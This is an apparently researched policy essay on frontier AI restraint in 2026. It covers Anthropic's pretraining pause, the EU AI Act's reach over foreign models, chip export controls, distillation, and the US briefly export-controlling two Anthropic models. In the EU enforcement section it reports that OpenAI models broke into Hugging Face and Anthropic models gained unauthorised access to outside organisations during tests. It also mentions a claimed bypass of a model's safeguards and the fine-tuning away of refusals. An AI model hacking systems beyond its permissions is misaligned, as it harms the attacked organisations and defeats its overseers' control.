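In November 2026 Anthropic showed a small degree of restraint by delaying pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay was at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called it "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capability work to projects that include alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

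Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is so small because Anthropic continued its other research.

Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept doing this throughout the period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

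Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that the 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The 60-day wait would delay it by only about four months, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei wants an extra year or two. Their estimates also come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they aren't an independent check on Lifland's.

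Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day promise hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He compares it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause in pretraining was real or whether Anthropic had reached a natural gap between training runs. Another replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

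The estimate of two to three days of delay leaves out the possibility that Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent a theft of its weights, which could stop a capability from spreading months early. Lifland also sees value in practising a waiting period before one is urgently needed.

The effect of one laboratory's restraint depends on how its rivals respond. In Gan's model, when one of two laboratories slows down slightly, the other always slows down too. With three laboratories, the rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is more than three times what each laboratory keeps anyway, and with four, only if it is more than eight times. Otherwise they speed up. Restraint by one laboratory therefore works best when it has few rivals, but even then it achieves much less than a common rule.

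Another reader of StanislavKrym's post explained why a worried company might still refuse to stop alone. If it thinks AI has an 80% chance of turning out well in its own hands and a 60% chance in a rival's, it will expect stopping to make things worse. But every developer can believe this about itself. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that companies and countries all face intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support international work on ways for everyone to slow down together.

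### Whose interest does caution serve?

A leading company may benefit from rules that make it hard for others to catch up. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American laboratories are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. The proposals would make other companies adopt testing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also doubts that the outside evaluators whom Amodei wants inside each company would stay independent. Bank supervisors have legal authority, but evaluators without it might come to hope for much better-paid jobs at the companies they evaluate.

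He also objected that Amodei was not worried enough to postpone selling shares to the public. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sale on 19 November raised $81 billion, the most of any first share sale on record. Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later. Announcing it before the sale would have been stronger evidence that the company was willing to lose money for safety.

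David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, told the laboratories to slow down and stop asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He would rather rely on product liability than have the government approve models. But if one company's restraint achieves little, a sincere company would ask for rules that bind everyone, and so would a company that wanted to burden its competitors, so we can't infer a company's motive from the request alone.

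Amodei supports a compulsory waiting period for models that advance the frontier. This is some evidence against a purely commercial motive, because the wait would hurt the leader most, as its followers could use the time to catch up. His view that a new law should not weaken companies' existing liability for harm, which Mowshowitz quotes, is also some evidence against such a motive. His support for export controls against China is much weaker evidence, since they also hold back Anthropic's competitors. It would be better evidence if a company gave evaluators powers it could not take back, or still supported a rule that burdened it after falling behind.

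The warnings may still be correct even if the people making them have a financial interest, and the best check is whether people without that interest reach the same conclusion. The British and American governments' tests also found large jumps in hacking ability. Lifland and Häggström want much stricter limits than Amodei does, which would hurt Anthropic along with everyone else. This agreement supports the case for slowing down, but not for letting Anthropic design the rules.

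Companies that argue for openness also have a commercial interest in it. Moonshot can reach more customers by publishing weights than it could serve on its own computers, and Hugging Face's business is sharing models. Their arguments need the same independent checking.

### Where the two sides part

People who want only a few actors to hold the most capable models usually worry most about an accident or an attack, while people who want many actors to hold them worry most about domination by those few. The two groups can agree on what a model can do and still disagree on how many actors should have it, because a second independent developer ends a monopoly but also adds a place where an accident could start.

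They also disagree about whether restriction works. The case for few actors assumes that the leaders can keep a capability to themselves long enough to use the time well. Stoica assumes that attackers will soon have something comparable. The lag in hacking ability is four to seven months, which partly supports each side. That is long enough to repair the worst flaws in important software, but far too short for the years of safety research that Lifland thinks necessary.

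Even a long lead helps only if the leader uses it to work on safety. Amodei expects a careful leader to do this and to influence others to follow, whereas Mowshowitz thinks the standard Anthropic sets for other developers is itself badly inadequate. In Gan's model, requiring every laboratory to put a quarter of its computing power into safety makes them all race faster, which cancels part of the benefit.

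The two sides also make different assumptions about defence. If wide access to a model helps defenders repair systems faster than attackers can break into them, it makes the world safer. This could be true for software but not for pathogens, because patches are much quicker to produce than vaccines.

The case for having few actors depends on someone being able to stop a leading developer that becomes careless or abuses its power. Competitors could do this if their models were nearly as strong, and a government could do it if it had inspectors inside the company and the authority to halt training. A single developer that neither could stop would have to remain trustworthy indefinitely, even if its owners changed.

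## Can one country's safety rules bind a model trained elsewhere?

A government can inspect a laboratory on its own territory, but most governments have no frontier laboratory to inspect. Some of them instead regulate foreign developers through laws with *extraterritorial reach*, which apply to companies or conduct outside the country that passed them. If such laws worked well, the control claim would be much weaker, because a government with no advanced AI of its own could help decide how safe other countries' models are.

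A government can easily write a law that covers a foreign company, but to make the company obey, the government needs something it can withhold or take away.

### What a government can use against a foreign developer

A country's leverage over a model trained elsewhere is usually access to its market. Its government can require every model sold there to meet its safety standards, as it does with imported cars.

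If a developer's only presence in a country is an online service, the government can try to block that service. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' personal data. The Chinese company had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores, but Italians could still download the weights of DeepSeek's models.

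If a company has assets and staff in a country, the courts there can seize its money and question its people. A company with neither may not pay a fine. In 2024, the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI, an American face-recognition company with no office in the EU, €30.5 million. The authority complained that earlier fines from other European authorities had not changed the company's behaviour.

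Governments can also refuse to buy a product, but that binds only their own suppliers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) recalls that American telephone companies, mostly small and rural, kept buying equipment from China's Huawei and ZTE after another congressional committee warned against it in 2012. The equipment was cheap and it worked, but removing it later cost taxpayers billions of dollars. The committee found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. *Fears grow over companies' use of cheaper, potentially dangerous Chinese AI* (Hodge, 2026) reports that regulators worry about companies unwittingly adopting Chinese models inside open-source software.

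### Whom the EU AI Act covers

The European Union has made the most ambitious attempt to regulate foreign models through its market. Its AI Act entered into force in 2024 and was amended in 2026. Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based.

*Article 3*, the European Commission's online edition of the Act's definitions, defines a *provider* broadly as anyone who develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the market under their own name, even for free. Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A company that gives away weights to win customers for its paid service would therefore be a provider. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market.

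The Act treats AI systems, the products that companies build on models, more strictly than models. It covers a foreign company that supplies or uses a system if people in the EU use the system's output. A company in Kenya that screens job applicants for a German client is covered even if it has never sold software in Europe. The Act has no matching rule for models. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Act's duties for importers and distributors also apply only to systems. A European website that passes on copies of a Chinese model is not legally the model's importer.

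A developer can also try to avoid a jurisdiction's rules by excluding it from the model's licence. When the Chinese company Tencent published the weights of Hunyuan-Large in 2024, its licence excluded the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea. Under the European Commission's guidelines, if a developer has clearly ruled out the EU market and a European company builds the model into a product for that market anyway, the European company counts as the model's provider. The Commission can then enforce the provider's duties against that company, although the company may know little about how the model was trained.

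### The authorised representative

A provider from outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the EU market, according to *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, can contact the representative instead of the provider.

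If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act, it must end the contract and immediately tell the AI Office why, as the German data protection consultancy DATUREX explains. That gives the office an early warning but leaves it without a contact in Europe. A representative doesn't have to hold any of the provider's money, so the arrangement does little to help collect a fine.

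### Ten septillion operations

The strictest duties apply to models with *systemic risk*, the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and the computers that hold them from attack.

The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer has used more than 10^25 operations to train a model, as the copy of the Commission's guidelines published by PPC Land (2025) explains. A common estimate of the number of operations is

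C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in its training data. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model uses 37 billion parameters per token and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.3 × 10^24, a third of the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B used 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, so C is about 3.8 × 10^25, nearly four times the threshold. Yet DeepSeek-V3 did at least as well as Llama on most tests. The presumption catches the less efficient model.

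Counting parameters alone would be no better. 张颖 (2026), in the Chinese column *欧盟的"有条件需要"* ("The EU's 'conditional need'"), equates the threshold with about 70 billion parameters. By the estimate above, a model of that size would cross the threshold only after training on about 24 trillion tokens.

The Commission can fill the gap by designating a model as systemic based on its capabilities. Under Article 51, as worded in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, it may act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. But the Act defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the standard moves with the frontier, much as DeepSeek's release tiers do. A model six months behind the leaders may still be dangerous, but its provider could argue that it doesn't meet the standard for designation.

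Checking the operation count is difficult too. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can count its parameters but cannot tell from them how many tokens the developer trained it on. A developer slightly above the threshold could report a number slightly below it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders, which objects that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. The letter asks the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about computing.

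### The limits of the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *Article 53* requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the data used to train the model.

A provider is exempt from the documentation and information duties if it releases a model under a free licence and publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. Article 54 also exempts it from appointing a representative. The provider must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary.

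None of these exemptions apply to a model with systemic risk, because making a dangerous model easy to download does not make it safer. For a small model, openness can replace some paperwork because anyone can examine the model.

The exemption still leaves a gap. DeepSeek-V3 fell below the computing threshold, so unless the Commission designated such a model, its developer would need neither a representative in Europe nor a plan for catastrophic risks.

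### When a European company takes on the duties

Most companies that adapt a foreign model do not become its provider. According to BDO's *Navigating the AI Act*, a company becomes the provider only if modifying the model takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

A third of DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 operations. Fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens, far more text than anyone needs to remove its refusals, would take about 2.2 × 10^20, or one five-thousandth as much. The rule spares small companies from accounting for training they did not do. But because it considers how much compute a change uses and not how the change affects safety, a company could remove every safeguard from a model without becoming responsible for it as a provider.

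A company that builds a product on the model has separate duties. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025), a company takes over a provider's duties for a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, if it puts its own name on the system, changes the system's purpose or modifies it substantially. The EU has postponed most requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028.

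### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, it can demand information, test a model, require a provider to reduce risks, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose fines. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

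The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the office to appoint independent experts to test a model, and to request access through an API or to the source code. If the tests raise serious concern about systemic risk across the EU, the Commission's *Article 93* allows the office to require the provider to reduce that risk. The office may talk to the provider before it demands anything. The procedures for testing and fining came into force only on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

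The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. For companies with a turnover below €500 million the maximum is €15 million, which could ruin a start-up but is small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

### What the EU has enforced so far

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the first formal requests to 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. The Commission did not name them, so it is not publicly known whether any were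 Chinese.

The European Commission may have sent AI companies two separate sets of requests. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) describes copyright questions sent to more than 30 companies and security questions sent to a smaller group of leading developers. The Commission asked the smaller group how they would stop people or other AI systems from stealing a model, and what they did when outside evaluators recommended changes. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) explains that these requests come before any formal investigation.

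The press has clearly linked only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, to an inquiry into incidents. OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face that summer, and Anthropic's had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during tests. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents and where they had affected the EU.

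In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the EU could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). As of late November, however, the only publicly known enforcement consisted of questions.

The two cases may also show a limit to the Act's scope. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a company places a model on the market, and OpenAI had not released the models that broke into Hugging Face. Constantin reports that lawyers think the Act therefore does not cover the tests. The exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test becomes a real-world one when the model attacks a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory to gather data, which describes a planned experiment better than an escape.

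If the lawyers are right, the EU has the least power to prevent a frontier company from losing control of a model internally before release, the danger for which the origin claim is most plausible. At that stage, only the government of the country where the company works could send inspectors.

The AI Office also has few people for the job. Before enforcement began, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek.

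### Which Chinese developers have signed the codes?

The EU's voluntary code for general-purpose AI covers transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while those that don't must satisfy the Commission in some other way. Twenty-six companies signed at the start, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). None of them was Chinese. Meta refused to sign but must still comply with the Act.

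The 2026 transparency code covers the labelling of content that AI has generated or altered. 张颖 reports that about 190 organisations had signed it by early August, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. No Chinese model developer had signed, and the only Chinese company 张颖 names as a signatory is the computer maker Lenovo.

The missing signatures have little bearing on catastrophic risk, since a watermark does not stop a cyberattack. They may not even show that Chinese developers object to labelling, which Chinese law already requires. 张颖 suggests that promoting open weights in Europe might prompt the Chinese government to restrict exports of the weights, but that staying away leaves developers with higher compliance costs and no say in the rules.

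### How far other countries' rules reach

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both require large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users. China's interim measures on generative AI date from 2023.

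| Rules | Foreign developers covered | If they disobey |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Any that place a general-purpose model on the EU market | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million; withdrawal of the model |
| SB 53 | Those that train models with more than 10^26 operations; most duties need revenue above $500 million | Up to $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act | Similar thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
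| AI Basic Act | Those whose conduct affects Korea's market or users; large ones need a local representative | Up to 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| China's interim measures | Those that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Authorities can have the service blocked |
| White House accord | None, unless they volunteer | No legal penalty |

Safety rules in the American states and South Korea use a training-compute threshold of 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. DeepSeek-V3 would have needed about thirty times as much training compute to reach it. These laws therefore mostly cover the largest American developers, whatever their wording about foreign ones.

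China's measures cover generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China, whether the provider is Chinese or foreign. They were written to protect people in China and exempt developers that do not offer such services there, so a Chinese company can publish weights for foreigners without going through the checks that the measures require for a chatbot offered to the public in China.

The White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by companies. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that six American companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. People in other countries would benefit if the auditors made the models safer, but their governments have no right to see the audits.

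### One model, three users

Suppose a company in Beijing trains a model with 2 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights under a free licence. It also sells access to the model online, including to Europeans. Three people download the weights: an engineer at a company in Berlin, a software developer in Nairobi and a criminal with private servers.

The Beijing company has placed a model with presumed systemic risk on the EU market. It must appoint a representative, test the model and reduce its risks, even though the model's licence is free. If it ignores the AI Office, the office can fine it and order it to withdraw the model. These penalties matter as long as the company wants European customers, but if it gives them up and has no assets in Europe, the EU has almost no way to enforce its rules against it.

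The Berlin company fine-tunes the model lightly and uses it in a customer-service chatbot under its own name. This makes it the provider of an AI system, but not of the model. It must tell customers that they are talking to a machine, and German authorities can fine it if it doesn't. Nobody requires it to check whether the model could help design a pathogen. If the AI Office later has the model withdrawn, the company's copy will keep working until the company turns it off.

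A developer in Nairobi uses a model trained in Beijing to build a health-advice app for Kenyans. Neither the EU's AI Act nor China's measures apply to the app. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 protects the users' medical details, but it does not require anyone in Beijing to test the model. If the developer sells the app to a clinic in Lisbon, the EU's rules for AI systems apply because people in the EU use its output. European officials could not inspect an office in Nairobi, but they could stop the clinic from using the app.

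A criminal running a model on private servers can remove its refusals and use it to break into hospitals' computer systems. Hacking is a crime almost everywhere, but the police still have to identify the attacker and arrest them, perhaps in a country that does not extradite. AI rules add nothing at this point, because a recall order won't delete the criminal's copy. If the attacker had rented computers from a cloud company, the company could have closed the account.

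The EU could have protected all three users' countries only before the weights came out, by making the Beijing company test the model and fix or withhold it. After that, the EU's power over anyone with a copy depends on whether that person wants to do business in Europe.

### Does the Brussels effect work for AI safety?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term *Brussels effect* for the EU's ability to set rules that companies follow worldwide. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), she explains how this happens without a treaty. The EU has a large market, strict rules and the staff to enforce them, and companies cannot avoid them by moving, because the rules depend on where their customers are. If making one product for everyone is cheaper than making a separate European version, companies apply the European standard everywhere. Other governments may also copy the law.

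Open weights should be a good case for the Brussels effect, because everyone downloads the same file. If the EU made a Beijing company train dangerous knowledge out of its model, a developer in Nairobi and an attacker would both get the safer version too. The developer of a closed model can more easily treat regions differently, by running stricter filters for European users than for everyone else.

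However, a developer can leave the market, as Tencent did on paper through its licence. The EU may also hesitate to push out a supplier whose product its own companies want. 张颖 reports that Siemens has built Alibaba's Qwen models into industrial software, and that Europeans became more interested in Chinese models after the American government briefly cut off access to Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

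DeepSeek's release policy is a small test of this question. It covers four risk areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, manipulation, and loss of control. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists all four and adds radiological and nuclear incidents and threats to fundamental rights. The EU's general-purpose AI code requires every signatory with a systemic-risk model to assess the same four areas, grouping radiological and nuclear dangers with the chemical and biological ones. DeepSeek also uses the EU's term, "systemic risk".

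The match on manipulation is the most interesting because in 2025 OpenAI dropped persuasion from the risks it tracks in its safety framework, so DeepSeek did not copy the full list from the best-known American company. DeepSeek's policy also appeared about three months after the AI Office began writing to companies in Asia.

But DeepSeek drew its red lines partly from the Chinese framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai laboratory. The first version of that framework came out in July 2025, the same month as the EU's code, and already included persuasion and manipulation. Researchers in many countries had been discussing all four dangers for years, so two groups that read the same research could easily write similar lists.

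The overlap is fair evidence that European vocabulary has reached China, directly or through others, but weak evidence that European law has changed what DeepSeek does, because a company can name a risk without acting on it. It would be much stronger evidence if DeepSeek adopted a burdensome measure that the EU requires and China does not. For example, the EU's code generally expects outside evaluators for the most capable models, whereas DeepSeek leaves its decisions to an internal committee that invites outside experts only when necessary. If DeepSeek began to give independent evaluators access before every major release, and said it did so to stay on the European market, that would be the Brussels effect.

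Uuk summarises a Financial Times report that the EU has renewed its push for a global agreement on AI through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. This suggests that European officials do not expect one country's safety rules to bind models trained elsewhere.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

An agreement could make each government responsible for its own developers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would set minimum safety standards and audit countries rather than companies. The organisation would certify countries whose regulators enforced the standards properly. Certified countries would ban imports of products that contain, or were made with, AI from uncertified countries. They could also stop selling those countries chips and other inputs for AI.

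This *jurisdictional certification* would solve the AI Office's problem with the company in Beijing. Chinese inspectors can enter the company's offices, and Chinese courts can seize its money. The Chinese government would have a reason to use these powers, because every exporter in the country would suffer if China lost its certificate.

Aviation already has a similar arrangement. In 2014 the American aviation authority decided that India's regulator did not meet international safety standards and barred Indian airlines from adding flights to the United States. The Americans had no power over Indian airports, but in response India hired and trained more inspectors, and it regained its safety rating in 2015.

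However, a border guard who can recognise an Indian aircraft cannot tell which model helped to write a piece of software or design a machine part. Companies that do not know which models their own products contain could not reliably tell customs officers either. Downloading free weights also involves no sale that a country could block, so the attacker with private servers would lose nothing if China lost its certificate.

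The largest countries would be the hardest to punish. Banning every product made with American or Chinese AI would hurt most importers more than the exporter, so the auditors would face great pressure to certify both countries. The Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it. Small countries would have much less protection if they failed an audit. A country with no frontier developer might lose export markets because it could not afford a regulator, even though it added almost nothing to the danger. The organisation could avoid this by certifying such countries automatically until someone there began to train large models.

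Certification would not cover military AI either. Trager and colleagues limited their proposal to civilian uses because they thought states would be more likely to accept it, so a government laboratory that trained a dangerous model for the army would need no certificate.

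## Can governments stop capability from reaching other countries?

A government that can't make a foreign developer follow its safety rules can still try to keep that developer from gaining dangerous capabilities. It can restrict the chips used to train and run models, the model outputs used for distillation, access to finished models, or the publication of weights. A restriction can be useful even if it only delays the spread of a capability, because defenders then have more time to prepare.

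The United States has restricted chip exports since October 2022, and in June 2026 it applied export controls to two finished models. China proposed its own controls that October.

### Chip controls in late 2026

American companies need a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send advanced chips to restricted destinations. BIS's policy has changed direction several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which set up a worldwide licensing system for chips. The rule also covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 BIS began judging applications to send chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming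 that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Chinese companies could also get American chips without importing them into China, for example by buying through a subsidiary abroad. Quartz (2026) reports questions about whether companies had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips this way in countries such as Malaysia. In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that such sales had needed a licence since 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

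Another way was to rent chips in somebody else's data centre. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule in effect since 19 November 2026, exporters need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere in the world will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies operating there.

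"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of peak speed, that many chips would take about four months to train a model like DeepSeek-V3 and four years to train one like Llama 3.1 405B. The same chips could also run many copies of a finished model.

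The limit applies to each data centre, or to a group of data centres linked to work as one, so a Chinese company could rent several hundred chips in each of twenty separate places. This would be enough to serve customers or run small experiments, but not to train one very large model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly. The rule is therefore better at slowing the development of new models than at limiting the use of existing ones. It also doesn't affect restricted chips that smugglers have already brought into China.

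The November rule removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its category for model weights. So the United States ended 2026 with no standing category for exports of closed weights, although its controls on renting chips had become stricter.

### How much delay do chip controls buy?

Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence, so nobody could measure the rule's full effect by early December. The early evidence is mostly about companies' plans. The Business Times reports that Z.AI had hoped to finish its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026. The model has about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4. One person familiar with the work said the new restrictions could delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later.

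Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects the American lead to grow from 3–6 months to 9 months, which is also Ahmed's upper estimate. That is plausible if Chinese companies start releasing models less often, but both figures are forecasts, and the measured lag had not grown by early December.

Chip controls usually delay a capability without blocking it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Suppose a control leaves a developer with 1/k of the computing power it would otherwise have. The computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, and the developer's supply grows by a factor of r. The control then delays that capability by

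ln k / ln(g × r) years

The table uses invented values, with g = 3.

| Computing power left | Delay if supply is flat (r = 1) | Delay if supply doubles yearly (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 15 months | 9 months |
| A tenth | 25 months | 15 months |

Better domestic chips (a higher r) and cheaper training (a higher g) both shorten the delay. Controls may encourage both, because a company that cannot buy Nvidia's chips has more reason to improve domestic ones and cut the cost of training.

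Part of Nvidia's advantage is CUDA, the software that developers use to program its chips. According to Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open-source CANN, its equivalent of CUDA. Other software lets programs written in PyTorch, which most AI developers use, run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Developers therefore no longer have to give up familiar tools to leave Nvidia. However, better software cannot make up for Huawei's much smaller output of chips.

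张颖 writes that DeepSeek trained its V4 model entirely on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, which would make V4 the first globally competitive model independent of American hardware. The dates give reason to doubt this, because Huawei had scheduled the first Ascend 950 chips for early 2026 and DeepSeek released V4 that spring, which left little time for a long training run.

The evidence that developers can train models with less compute is stronger. DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama 3.1 405B with about a twelfth of the training compute. American developers can use the same methods, so greater efficiency doesn't necessarily bring Chinese companies closer to the frontier. But it lets them reach any particular capability sooner, which matters more to a hospital preparing for attacks than how far those companies are from the frontier.

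### Distillation

A developer with few chips can reduce the number it needs by training on a stronger model's answers. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that an American model has to answer a difficult question only once, and a Chinese team can then reuse the answer in training.

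In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translated them with a smaller OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan described using OpenAI's GPT-4o to write plans for teams of AI agents. They trained a smaller model to organise such teams itself.

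The two projects show why distillation is difficult to stop. A developer can look for accounts that send huge numbers of systematic questions and ban them or limit what they receive. But 5,000 answers is few enough to look like ordinary use, and someone copying a model could spread the questions over many accounts. The model being copied also doesn't have to be new. GPT-4o was nearly two years old when the Meituan paper appeared, so protecting only the latest models would not have prevented that project.

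The law does little to stop distillation, which is generally legal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, but those terms are hard to enforce against a company in another country. When American officials complained to Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July 2026, the regulators defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but made no concrete commitments.

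What a successful crackdown would achieve depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the developers' work disagreed, and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as other causes. The delay to GLM-5.5 suggests that blocking distillation can slow a company. But a developer that loses access to American models' answers could also put more effort into its own research. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work.

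### How the United States withdrew two models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small group of American organisations access to Mythos so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. The EU got access about two months later, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). In June Anthropic released two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

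A few days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that both models needed an export licence. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the order covered every location outside the United States and every foreign person inside it. An administration official told Axios that another company claimed to have got past Mythos's safeguards. The government had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official wanted the model locked down for perhaps a few weeks, until the government's national security systems were better protected.

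The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company switched both models off for everyone, Americans included, to be sure of complying. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic disputed the reason for the order. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It added that this had revealed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

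Later that month the government let a few American cybersecurity companies use Mythos 5 again. It also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to approved partners. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the restrictions.

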